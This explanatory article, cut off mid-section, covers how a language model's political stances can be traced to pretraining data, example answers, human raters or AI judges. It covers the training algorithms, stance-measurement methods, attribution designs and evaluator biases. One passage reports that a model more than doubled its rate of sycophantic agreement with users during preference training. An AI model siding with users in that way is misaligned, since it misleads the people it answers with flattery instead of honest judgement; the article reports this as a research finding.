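# Attributing a trained model's value profile to its judge, pretraining data or human raters

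## How a language model is trained and how its values are measured

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A chat assistant is a language model that its developer has trained further, in several stages, to answer questions and follow instructions. Some questions people ask assistants have no factual answer. In reply to "Should immigration be reduced?", one assistant may argue for a reduction, another may argue against it, and others may present both sides without choosing one. A model's value profile is the pattern of stances it takes on a defined set of such questions, as measured by a stated method.

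*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes value-laden questions from factual ones with two examples about immigration. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a judgement, while "What is the current immigration rate?" has a factual answer, which gives no information about values.

Many people influence the answers an assistant gives. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) lists the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowdworkers who gave feedback and the model's designers. Recent training methods also use other language models to write example answers and judge quality.

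### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The text on immigration will include editorials, forum arguments, party programmes and statistical reports, and the model learns which continuations are common after which openings. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The developers, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and other sources. They then trained them on another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering.

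A stance can enter here from the people who wrote the text or from the developers, who choose the sources and decide what to repeat. For example, the Olmo team gave extra weight to documents that an automatic classifier rated as high quality, so a highly rated essay could count for more than a lower-rated forum post arguing the opposite.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "Should immigration be reduced?", it may produce an opinion, a second survey question or a comment thread. Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" after the question to get their base models to answer. Some base models have also been trained on assistant-style text. The Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of pretraining, which makes the distinction between pretraining and post-training (all the training that comes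 after it) less clear.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and training raises the probability of that answer given the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the early form of the method at OpenAI. About 40 contractors supplied example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts. If a contractor had answered the immigration question by arguing for lower immigration, the model would have become more likely to produce similar text.

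The researchers chose the contractors with a screening test, partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. They then wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases with them in a shared chat room. Some of the stances that appear to come from the contractors could therefore come from the researchers.

Three years later, other models wrote many of the examples. The SFT sets for Olmo 3 contain over two million prompts each. The version that reasons before it answers was trained on replies to ordinary chat prompts from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. For the version that answers directly, the team replaced old replies by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. Ettinger and colleagues also report filtering out examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. A developer has reason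 to use such a filter only if answers written by another model can contain political stances.

### Preference data

Training also uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which answer is better. Suppose one answer to the immigration question reads "Yes, lower numbers would ease the pressure on housing", and the other explains that economists disagree and that much depends on a country's aims. If someone marks the second as better, the label might reflect a political view, a preference for balance, or a preference for longer answers. The value gap of a pair is how far apart the two answers are in stance, as opposed to style. When both answers take the same side, the label gives no direct information about stance.

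A rater is a person who labels or scores answers. At OpenAI, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs to compare. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. For most comparisons, only one rater gave a verdict.

A language model can do the same job, and it is called a judge when its labels or scores serve as the training signal. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes how this worked for UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset. Several models wrote four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the highest overall score became the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one. None of the four criteria is about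 politics, but a judge could still give answers on one side of the immigration debate higher scores for truthfulness or helpfulness.

Some preference pairs are labelled without anyone comparing the answers. For Olmo 3, the developers marked answers from a strong model (Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters) as preferred and answers from a very weak one (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion) as rejected, assuming that the strong model's answers are better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference stage used 125,000 of these pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. Any consistent difference in how the two Qwen models discuss immigration enters the data, although nobody preferred it. The same paper finds that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled its rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user) during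 this stage. Training on only the strong-against-weak pairs left that rate higher than training on only the judged pairs.

A judge is itself a pretrained and tuned model, shaped by its own authors, example answers, and raters or judges. The judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, much as an assistant does. A stance in a judge's verdicts can therefore come from the same kinds of sources as a stance in the model it trains. Often the stance can't be traced past the judge, because the makers of many open models, including Qwen3, have not released their pretraining data.

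### Training on preferences

Developers use preferences to train a model in two main ways. They can train it on scores for the answers it writes, or directly on stored preference pairs. The model being trained is called the policy.

Scores may come from a reward model, a model fitted to preference data so that it assigns a number to any answer. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score. Reward models usually start this way, so pretraining and example answers have already shaped them before they are trained on any comparisons. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log-odds that a rater would prefer one to the other, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two preferences. A difference of zero means that both are equally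 likely. If the even-handed immigration answer scores 1.1 points above the restrictive one, the reward model predicts that raters prefer it by about three to one.

The labels used to train a reward model can also come from a judge. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced UltraRM, a reward model trained with AI feedback. A developer can instead leave out the reward model and have the judge score each answer as the policy writes it.

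In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a separate network called the critic estimates the expected score. PPO then makes answers that score above the estimate more probable. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point, the reference model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. As *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains, it compares each answer's score with the average score of the policy's own answers. Suppose the policy answers the immigration question four times and a judge gives scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and does not directly change the likelihood of the middle two. If all four scores were equal, the policy would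 learn nothing from them, and the Olmo team discards such groups. Both PPO and GRPO can reward only what the policy already writes at least occasionally. If every sampled answer is a polite refusal, even a judge with strong views on immigration can have little effect on the policy's views.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model's probabilities for the same answers. It doesn't require a reward model or new answers from the model being trained. The result therefore depends as much on who wrote the stored answers as on who labelled them.

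Recent open recipes combine these methods. *Tulu 3* (2024) set out a sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where the model earns a reward only if its answer is verifiably correct, so the last stage had no judge whose opinions could influence the model. Olmo 3 follows the same sequence but adds a judge to the last stage, which uses a variant of GRPO. A rule-based checker handles mathematics, while Qwen3 32B scores open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1 without a reference answer. General chat supplies about a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning model. Some of these come from a collection of real conversations that includes political debates, so a question like the one about immigration can reach the judge.

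### Three ways to take a value profile

The oldest of the three methods is based on opinion polling. Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a US survey series. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers given by the American public and by 60 demographic groups within it. The researchers show the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. They exclude refusals and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

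Suppose, with invented numbers, that the options are "decreased", "kept at the present level" and "increased", and that the model gives their letters probabilities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06. Rescaled to sum to one, these give an opinion distribution of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If the public splits 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.25. This distance measures how much probability must move, and how many places along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike a simple count of mismatches, it treats "decreased" as further from "increased" than from the middle option. Dividing the distance by its largest possible value, 2, and subtracting the result from one gives an alignment score of 0.875.

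*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same questions for a coarser measure. It keeps only those on which two groups have different majority answers, which leaves 200 for political party. A model that matches the Democratic majority on 110 of them, the Republican majority on 70 and neither on 20 would have a Democratic agreement score of 110/180, or 0.61. Both methods use American questions written in English. A model's answers can also depend on the wording of a prompt and the order of its options, so Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with both changed.

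People rarely ask an assistant multiple-choice questions, so a second method lets it answer freely. Bhatia and colleagues assembled 550 questions on 11 topics from prompts written by people in 75 countries. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that an answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic. GPT-4o is an evaluator here, meaning a model that measures another model but takes no part in its training. Its own leanings may still affect the labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent of them.

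Scoring has to account for the direction of each question, so a "yes" to "Should immigration be reduced?" counts as opposing immigration. Suppose the five answers to a question receive support probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, and the averages are 0.20 support, 0.60 neutral and 0.20 oppose. Averaging these figures over all the immigration questions gives the model's profile for the topic. However, a model whose answers switch between sides can have the same averages as one that always writes the same vague paragraph.

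Log-odds can show changes in a model's preferences that a tally of its top answers would not. The researcher fixes two answers and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, the log-odds are ln 3, or 1.10. If the tuned model gives them 0.24 and 0.20, the log-odds fall to 0.18. A tally would record "Yes" for both models despite this shift. DPO's objective also uses log-odds, comparing those of the preferred answer over the rejected one in the model being trained with those in the reference model. However, the researcher picks the answers, and the model might never write either of them unprompted. Each additional token also lowers an answer's probability, so it is best to compare two models on the same pair of answers.

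These methods can give different value profiles for the same model. A model may answer an open question with a balanced essay, yet clearly favor one side in the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters of a survey question. Profiles can be compared only if they come from the same method and the same questions.

Suppose two assistants take the same free-answer test, and one averages 0.20 support for immigration while the other averages 0.45. Ouyang and colleagues trace a model's behaviour to the underlying model and its training data, the fine-tuning data and the training method. Two assistants can differ in all of these at once. They may have been trained on different web pages, on example answers written by different people or models, and on verdicts from different raters or judges, using different algorithms. Attribution means finding out which of these differences caused the gap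 in scores.

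## What it means to attribute a value to a source, and what confounds it

A claim that an assistant's stance on immigration comes from its judge is a claim about what would have happened with a different judge. A researcher can test it by training the model twice with the same base model, example answers, prompts and algorithm, but a different judge each time. If the model averages 0.45 support for immigration with judge A and 0.38 with judge B, then using A instead of B raised support by 0.07. Attribution in this counterfactual sense means changing one ingredient, keeping the others fixed, and measuring how the value profile changes.

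The claim that a judge caused a model's stance is incomplete without a stated alternative, because the effect depends on what would replace the judge. Judge A might raise support by 0.07 compared with judge B, lower it by 0.02 compared with a group of human raters, and make no difference compared with a judge that has the same preferences.

Chance also affects the outcome, because two training runs with identical ingredients produce slightly different models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured this by fine-tuning the same models on the same data with three random seeds, which determine choices such as the order of the examples. The study scored each run on 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose differently when a treatment is described by its 90 percent survival rate rather than its 10 percent mortality rate. The scores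 varied a little between seeds, slightly more than the models' factual knowledge did. A difference of 0.07 between models trained with different judges would mean little if two runs with the same judge differed by 0.05.

A counterfactual effect doesn't show how the judge caused it. Suppose judge A has no preference between the sides of the immigration debate but gives long answers higher scores, and long answers are more likely to mention the benefits of immigration. Replacing judge A would change the model's stance, even though the model didn't copy that stance from the judge. To show copying, a researcher would also have to measure the judge's stance and find that the model moved towards it.

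### Resemblance and timing

Retraining a large model is expensive, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial one, so many studies rely on indirect evidence. Some show that a model's answers resemble the opinions of a possible source. Suppose an assistant answers survey questions much as its raters do. The raters may have caused this, but if most of the pretraining text expresses the same opinions, the assistant might have answered the same way with other raters. Raters can also influence a model without it coming to share their opinions. Raters who want less immigration may still follow instructions to reward balanced answers, and their ratings then make the model more neutral than they are.

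Other studies test copies of the model saved between training stages to see when a stance appears. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that the total proportion of bias it measured was 17.8 percent in a pretrained model, 35.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2 percent after DPO and 51.5 percent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The total rose at each stage, but the figures don't show what in the stage caused the rise. For example, if the last stage rewarded only verifiably correct answers, as in Tulu 3, it must have added its roughly five points without any rater's or judge's opinions.

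*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that post-training, not pretraining, introduces bias in how models judge international conflicts. Knowing when the bias enters doesn't by itself show that humans are its source, because post-training can include example answers and verdicts from other models as well as from people.

A stance can also depend on pretraining but appear only later. Supervised fine-tuning may teach a model to answer the immigration question, while the opinion in the answer comes from the pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues similarly distinguish latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which shows in its answers.

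One study used a crossed design to test whether pretraining or instruction tuning mattered more for cognitive biases. It took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had tuned them on different instruction datasets, and fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. Models that shared a base model had more similar bias scores than models that shared an instruction dataset, the opposite of what we would expect if the biases came from the instruction data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two common datasets.

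This is better evidence about sources than a before-and-after comparison, but it concerns reasoning errors rather than political or moral stances. The ranking also depends on which models and datasets the researchers crossed. They picked OLMo and T5 partly because the tuned versions had clearly different biases. The instruction data might have mattered more if the base models had been more similar or the datasets had differed more sharply.

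### How the starting model and the judge combine

For preference training, a short derivation shows how the judge's scores combine with the model's starting point. Developers want the policy to write answers that score highly without moving too far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, express this as maximising

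average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

The average is over the answers the policy writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the same answers, of ln(P_new / P_ref), where P_new is the policy's probability for an answer and P_ref is the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The constant β sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset a given divergence.

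The best possible policy gives each answer y the probability

P_new(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. To see why this policy is best, call the right-hand side the target, T(y). Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β ln(T(y) / P_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the quantity to maximise becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from the target. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are identical, so the maximum occurs when the policy equals the target.

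Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. However, Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we divide the formula for an answer A by the formula for an answer B. Taking logarithms gives

ln(P_new(A) / P_new(B)) = ln(P_ref(A) / P_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β.

The new log-odds are the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two models trained with the same judge can therefore end with different stances if they started from different reference models.

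DPO has the same solution, where the reward gap is the labeller's log-odds of preferring A to B. Suppose β is 0.1 and a judge prefers "Yes" to "No" in 55 percent of comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, and dividing by β gives about 2. At the exact solution, this slight preference would multiply the odds of "Yes" by about e², or 7.4.

Some papers define β as the inverse. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by β and gives the KL penalty a weight of 1/β. A large β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model, whereas in Rafailov and colleagues' definition it keeps the policy close. Using a β of 0.1 from Rafailov and colleagues in the 2026 paper's formula would give a shift of 0.02 instead of 2.

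The formula is of limited use for attribution. The reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so its log-odds already combine the effects of pretraining and example answers. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, any model can be described as a reward-trained version of any other, with the log-ratio of their probabilities as the reward. They use this to compare Gemma with Llama, although neither is a tuned version of the other. So if a model differs from another as if some reward had acted on it, that is no evidence that a judge's scores caused the difference.

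The derivation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but developers stop after a limited number of steps. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, tested how much this matters. They proved that, at the exact optimum, a set of preference data changes the log-odds between two answers by the same amount whatever the reference model, so the effects of several datasets add together and their order does not matter. They then split UltraFeedback into nine datasets by the origin of the prompts and trained four small models on them in different orders, using a method closely related to DPO.

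Changing the order altered the models' log-odds by at most twice as much as retraining with a new seed did. The researchers also predicted the combined effect of several datasets by adding up their separate effects, and the error was within the same limit. Adding log-odds is therefore a reasonable approximation for preference datasets in short training runs. The researchers compared results only within each base model, so they did not test whether a dataset produces the same shift in Llama as in Qwen.

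### Why the judge's share depends on scale and order

Suppose a model can answer "Should immigration be reduced?" only with "Yes" or "No". In this invented example, one reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 20 percent, and another gives it 50 percent. One judge scores both answers equally, so its reward gap divided by β is 0. The other judge scores "Yes" higher, and its gap divided by β is 2. The four combinations produce the following probabilities of "Yes".

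| | Judge scores both answers equally | Judge scores "Yes" higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model at 20% | 20% | 65% |
| Reference model at 50% | 50% | 88% |

For example, a probability of 20 percent has log-odds of ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39. Adding 2 gives 0.61, which corresponds to the probability of 65 percent.

The model in the top left and the one in the bottom right differ in both ingredients, and their probabilities of "Yes" differ by 68 percentage points. How much of that difference is due to the judge depends on which ingredient we change first. If we change the reference model first, the probability rises from 20 to 50 percent, and then to 88 percent with the new judge, so the reference model contributes 30 points and the judge 38. If we change the judge first, the probability rises from 20 to 65 percent and then to 88 percent, so the judge contributes 45 points and the reference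 model 23. Both calculations are correct, and they use the same four models.

The order matters when contributions are measured in probability, because a given change in log-odds moves a probability more near 50 percent than near 0 or 100 percent. The same judge would raise a probability of 1 percent to only about 7 percent. In log-odds, the base contributes 1.39 and the judge 2 in either order.

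The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles the problem of order by crediting each ingredient with its average contribution over every order in which the ingredients could be added. Here the base gets about 27 points and the judge about 41, which add up to 68. This divides the total fairly but hides the interaction between the two ingredients. Changing only the base adds 30 points and changing only the judge adds 45, but changing both adds 68, not 75. The Shapley value splits the missing 7 points equally between them.

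Averaging over orders soon requires many training runs. Nine preference datasets have 511 possible combinations, and each would normally need its own run. Tamine and colleagues did only nine runs and estimated the rest by adding up the log-odds changes. They then calculated each dataset's Shapley value for raising the scores given by three reward models. The values were broadly similar across the three, but ShareGPT and UltraChat stood apart from the other datasets on UltraRM's scores. The researchers note that a dataset's Shapley value depends on the chosen measure. For example, a dataset could contribute a lot to helpfulness scores and nothing to a model's stance on immigration.

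A statement such as "60 percent of the stance is due to the judge" therefore needs a scale and an order. In the example, the judge's share is 56 or 66 percent of the change in probability, depending on the order, and 59 percent of the change in log-odds. Shares make even less sense when ingredients have opposite effects. If the judge lowered the log-odds by 1 while the base raised them by 1.39, the total change would be 0.39, and the base's share would be about 360 percent. Reporting the results for all four models is more informative, because readers can then calculate the effects on any scale.

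### Sources with a common origin

The example assumes that a researcher can change the base model and the judge independently. In real training pipelines, the possible sources of a stance often share origins. English-speaking raters may have read the same newspapers and websites that supplied the pretraining text, and the judge may have learned from similar text and people. If the base model, the judge and the raters all lean towards supporting immigration, the finished model will resemble each of them, and comparing it with each can't show which one the stance came from.

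A shared origin can also confound an experiment. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the values of the language model they start from. If a developer replaces Llama with Gemma as the starting point of both the policy and the reward model, the reference log-odds and the reward gap both change, and the experiment measures their combined effect. To measure the effect of the policy's starting point alone, the developer would have to keep the old reward model.

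### One model in several roles

The same language model may write the example answers, judge the policy's answers and evaluate the result. In Olmo 3, for example, Qwen3 32B wrote preferred answers for the preference pairs and served as the judge in the final stage. A researcher who replaced only that judge would measure the effect of Qwen's scores but miss its influence through the preference pairs.

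Overlap between the evaluator and the source of the training data causes a different problem. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, show that a language model tends to give higher marks to a model trained on text that it or a related model wrote. They call this preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of a base model on each set of answers. The same three models then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs, choosing the better answer to each question in two standard sets.

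Their preference leakage score measures how much better a model does when its own teacher evaluates it. Suppose the GPT-4o-trained model wins 60 percent of its comparisons with the Gemini-trained model when GPT-4o evaluates them, but only 40 percent when Gemini does. Its average is 50 percent, so its result with its own teacher is 20 percent above its average. The same is true of the Gemini-trained model, so the score for the pair is 20 percent. With Mistral 7B as the base model, the actual scores were 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

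The zero is harder to interpret than the large scores. GPT-4o and Llama may not have favoured their own students, or they may both have favoured the same features in both students. The score can't distinguish these cases, because it is based only on disagreement between the two evaluators.

Leakage was smaller when the evaluator was a different model from the teacher's family. The leakage score was 8.9 percent with evaluators from the same series as the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8 percent with older models from the same family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training method also mattered. When the large models only chose between pairs of answers for DPO and did not write the answers, the score fell to 5.2 percent. This suggests that a model's former judge is a less biased evaluator than the author of its example answers, but still not a neutral one.

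Much of the effect seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing formatting reduced it almost as much. The evaluators did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. However, a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time, so their answers evidently had recognisable traits that came from their teachers.

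Leakage does not appear in every setting. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on advice that Claude wrote for dental hygiene students, then had five evaluators score the results on seven measures. No evaluator met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. However, this strict criterion required a statistically clear difference from a control evaluator, and for favouring the training data's source, it required that difference in both small models. The study was also preliminary, and its evaluators scored single answers against a rubric, which may give their own preferences less influence than choosing the better of two answers.

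Both studies measured judgements of quality. Labelling an answer as supporting or opposing immigration is a narrower task, and neither study shows how much leakage affects such labels. To rule out leakage, a researcher can have several unrelated evaluators label the same answers and check whether the difference between two trained models remains.

### An evaluator's zero point

An evaluator can also be wrong about every model in the same way. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put language models through 20 political role-play scenarios. Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the answers from −100 (completely right-leaning) to 100 (completely left-leaning). As a check, these evaluators also scored three answers written to be clearly left-leaning, clearly right-leaning and balanced. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one,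 which should have been near zero, 15.5.

The evaluators may have treated a moderate left-leaning position as the centre, but the scale itself could also explain the result. Each evaluator rated an answer on ten traits, five of which counted as left-leaning and five as right-leaning. "Nuanced pragmatism" (weighing competing values and practical consequences) counted towards the left, and "moral certainty" (confident judgement with little acknowledgement of ambiguity) counted towards the right. A balanced answer will show plenty of pragmatism and little certainty. If it receives 18 out of 20 for pragmatism, 4 for certainty and the midpoint of 10 for everything else, the paper's weights place it 13 points to the left, although it takes no side on any issue.

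The three evaluators' scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so close agreement between them does not show that zero on the scale is neutral. In the paper's summary of overall scores, seven of the eight tested models average between about 25 and 39. Measured from the balanced answer instead of zero, they lean left by about 9 to 23 points. This correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced answer.

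This kind of error is less serious for attribution than preference leakage is. If an evaluator adds 15 points to every model's score, subtracting one model's score from another's removes the error. Leakage adds more to one model's score than to the other's, so it remains in the difference and can look like an effect of training. But even a shared error may not cancel completely. On the PoliticsBench scale, the balanced answer is 35 points from the left-leaning one and 78 from the right-leaning one. Unless the right-leaning answer is more extreme, moving a model to the right would change its score more than moving it equally far to the left.

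### Post-training as a bundle

Comparing a base model with its tuned version measures the combined effect of every training step in between, and the steps can affect each other. For instance, if example answers have already taught a model to decline political questions, a judge used later will seem to have no effect on its politics, though the same judge might have had a large effect if used earlier.

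Researchers may also measure the base model and the trained model differently. If only the base model gets extra text in its prompt, that text can cause part of the difference between the two value profiles. Giving both models the same prompt avoids this problem, but the base model may then produce few usable answers. Measuring the log-odds between two fixed answers, with the same prompt for both models, avoids both problems.

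### What a judge swap leaves out

The most direct test of a judge's influence is to replace the judge and keep everything else the same, but this measures only how the two judges differ. We can think of each judge's reward gap as the sum of a part shared by all available judges and a part specific to that judge. Subtracting one training run's results from the other's cancels the shared part.

Suppose the reward gap divided by β is 2.0 for one judge and 1.5 for the other, and the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 20 percent. Training raises this to 65 percent with the first judge and 53 percent with the second, so swapping the judges changes the probability by 12 points. Compared with a judge that has no preference, however, the first judge raises it by 45 points and the second by 33. If the ratio were 2.0 for both judges, swapping them would change nothing, and a reader might wrongly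 conclude that judges don't influence the model's stance.

Judges from different companies have a lot in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that three of them made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. To detect a shared preference, a researcher needs a comparison without it, such as randomly assigned labels or a judge trained to have a different preference. Human raters can also serve as the comparison, but only if they don't share the preference.

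The table lists the main research designs, starting with those that change nothing about how the model is trained.

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a model's profile with the opinions of raters, a judge or the public | Nothing | Everything | A resemblance, whatever its cause |
| Test the same model before and after a training stage | The whole stage | The base model and all earlier stages | The combined effect of everything in that stage, given the starting model |
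| Repeat a training run, as Itzhak and colleagues did | The random seed | All ingredients | The amount of variation due to chance |
| Train on different pretraining text | The text | Architecture and all later training | The effect of the difference between the texts |
| Use the same preference data on different base models | The base model | Preference data and algorithm | The effect of all differences between the base models, including their text and architecture |
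| Collect labels from different groups of raters | The raters | Base model, prompts, answers and algorithm | The effect of the differences between the groups |
| Swap the judge | The judge | Base model, prompts and algorithm | The effect of the differences between the judges, but not of what they have in common |
| Replace a judge's labels with random ones | Whether the labels contain a preference | Base model, prompts, answers and algorithm | The full effect of the judge's preferences, including those it shares with other judges |
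| Train on a judge's scores for unrelated text | The judge | Base model and text | Influence that does not depend on the text discussing the value in question |
| Cross two base models with two datasets or judges | Two ingredients, in all four combinations | Everything else | The effect of each ingredient and their interaction, on a stated scale |
| Train on each preference dataset alone and add up the changes, as Tamine and colleagues did | Which datasets the model learns from | Base model and algorithm | Each dataset's approximate contribution to a chosen measure |

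## Comparing base models with their tuned versions

The simplest way to look for the source of a stance is to ask finished assistants from different developers the same questions. Researchers don't have to train a model and can include commercial ones. But the comparison gives weak evidence about the source, because two assistants can differ in every part of their training at once.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from eight countries. They had each model describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, using prompts that did not ask for an opinion, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers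 had tagged the people with 61 ideological labels, such as support for the European Union, so they could average the ratings by ideology.

Models from Western countries gave relatively high ratings to people tagged with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries rated the same people relatively low. Buyl and colleagues also compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison varies both language and developer, and the team found that each makes a difference. Because each model rated its own descriptions, a gap could also come from how the models rate text rather than how they describe people.

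A developer's country is a proxy for many differences between models. Buyl and colleagues list architecture, the choice of training data, post-training and system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) as places where an ideology could enter. The models they studied also ranged from 7 to 405 billion parameters. *Large Means Left* (2025), which used statements from a German voting advice tool, found a stronger left lean in models with 70 billion parameters than in models with 7 or 8 billion, so some of the gap between a large American model and a small Saudi one may come from size. Models from the same country also differ. According to PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Google's Gemini strongly preferred progressive values, while xAI's Grok tended towards conservative nationalism.

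Finished models from different developers differ in so many ways that researchers can attribute similar results to different sources. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had four finished models, two American, one Chinese and one Russian, choose between two countries' accounts of historical events. On its page about the project, the research institute AIRI links the resulting biases to mostly Western training data. Buyl and colleagues link the biases they found to the models' creators. Neither comparison can show which explanation is right, because the developers chose both the pretraining data and everything that followed.

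### The first base–tuned pairs

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version removes most of these differences, because the two share a developer, architecture, size and pretraining data. The difference between them is post-training. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer gives access to both versions.

Santurkar and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind using nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models answered most like moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's later tuned models answered most like liberals and people on high incomes.

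OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-003 matched both liberals and very conservative people less closely than the base model davinci did, and the drop was larger for conservatives. Its alignment score was 0.721 with liberals, down from 0.774, and 0.661 with very conservative people, down from 0.772. One reason for the lower scores is that text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99 percent of its probability to a single option, whereas the members of any real group disagree with each other. When the researchers compared it with each group's most common answers instead of the full spread, its answers were close to those of liberals and moderates.

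AI21's tuned model did not show the same shift. It scored 0.804 with moderates and 0.788 with liberals, much like the base models. The liberal pattern therefore seems to come from something in OpenAI's post-training rather than from post-training in general. However, AI21 had disclosed so little that one of its supposed base models may already have had some instruction tuning, which would hide part of any change.

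The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the contractors described in OpenAI's published research, who were mostly young people with degrees. Santurkar and colleagues noted the match but declined to conclude that the models reflected the contractors' opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workforce behind its commercial models.

### Seven pairs from seven developers

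Bladon and Bent's *It's the humans, not the data* compares attitudes towards countries in the base and tuned versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three of the models came from Western developers (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four from Chinese developers (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4).

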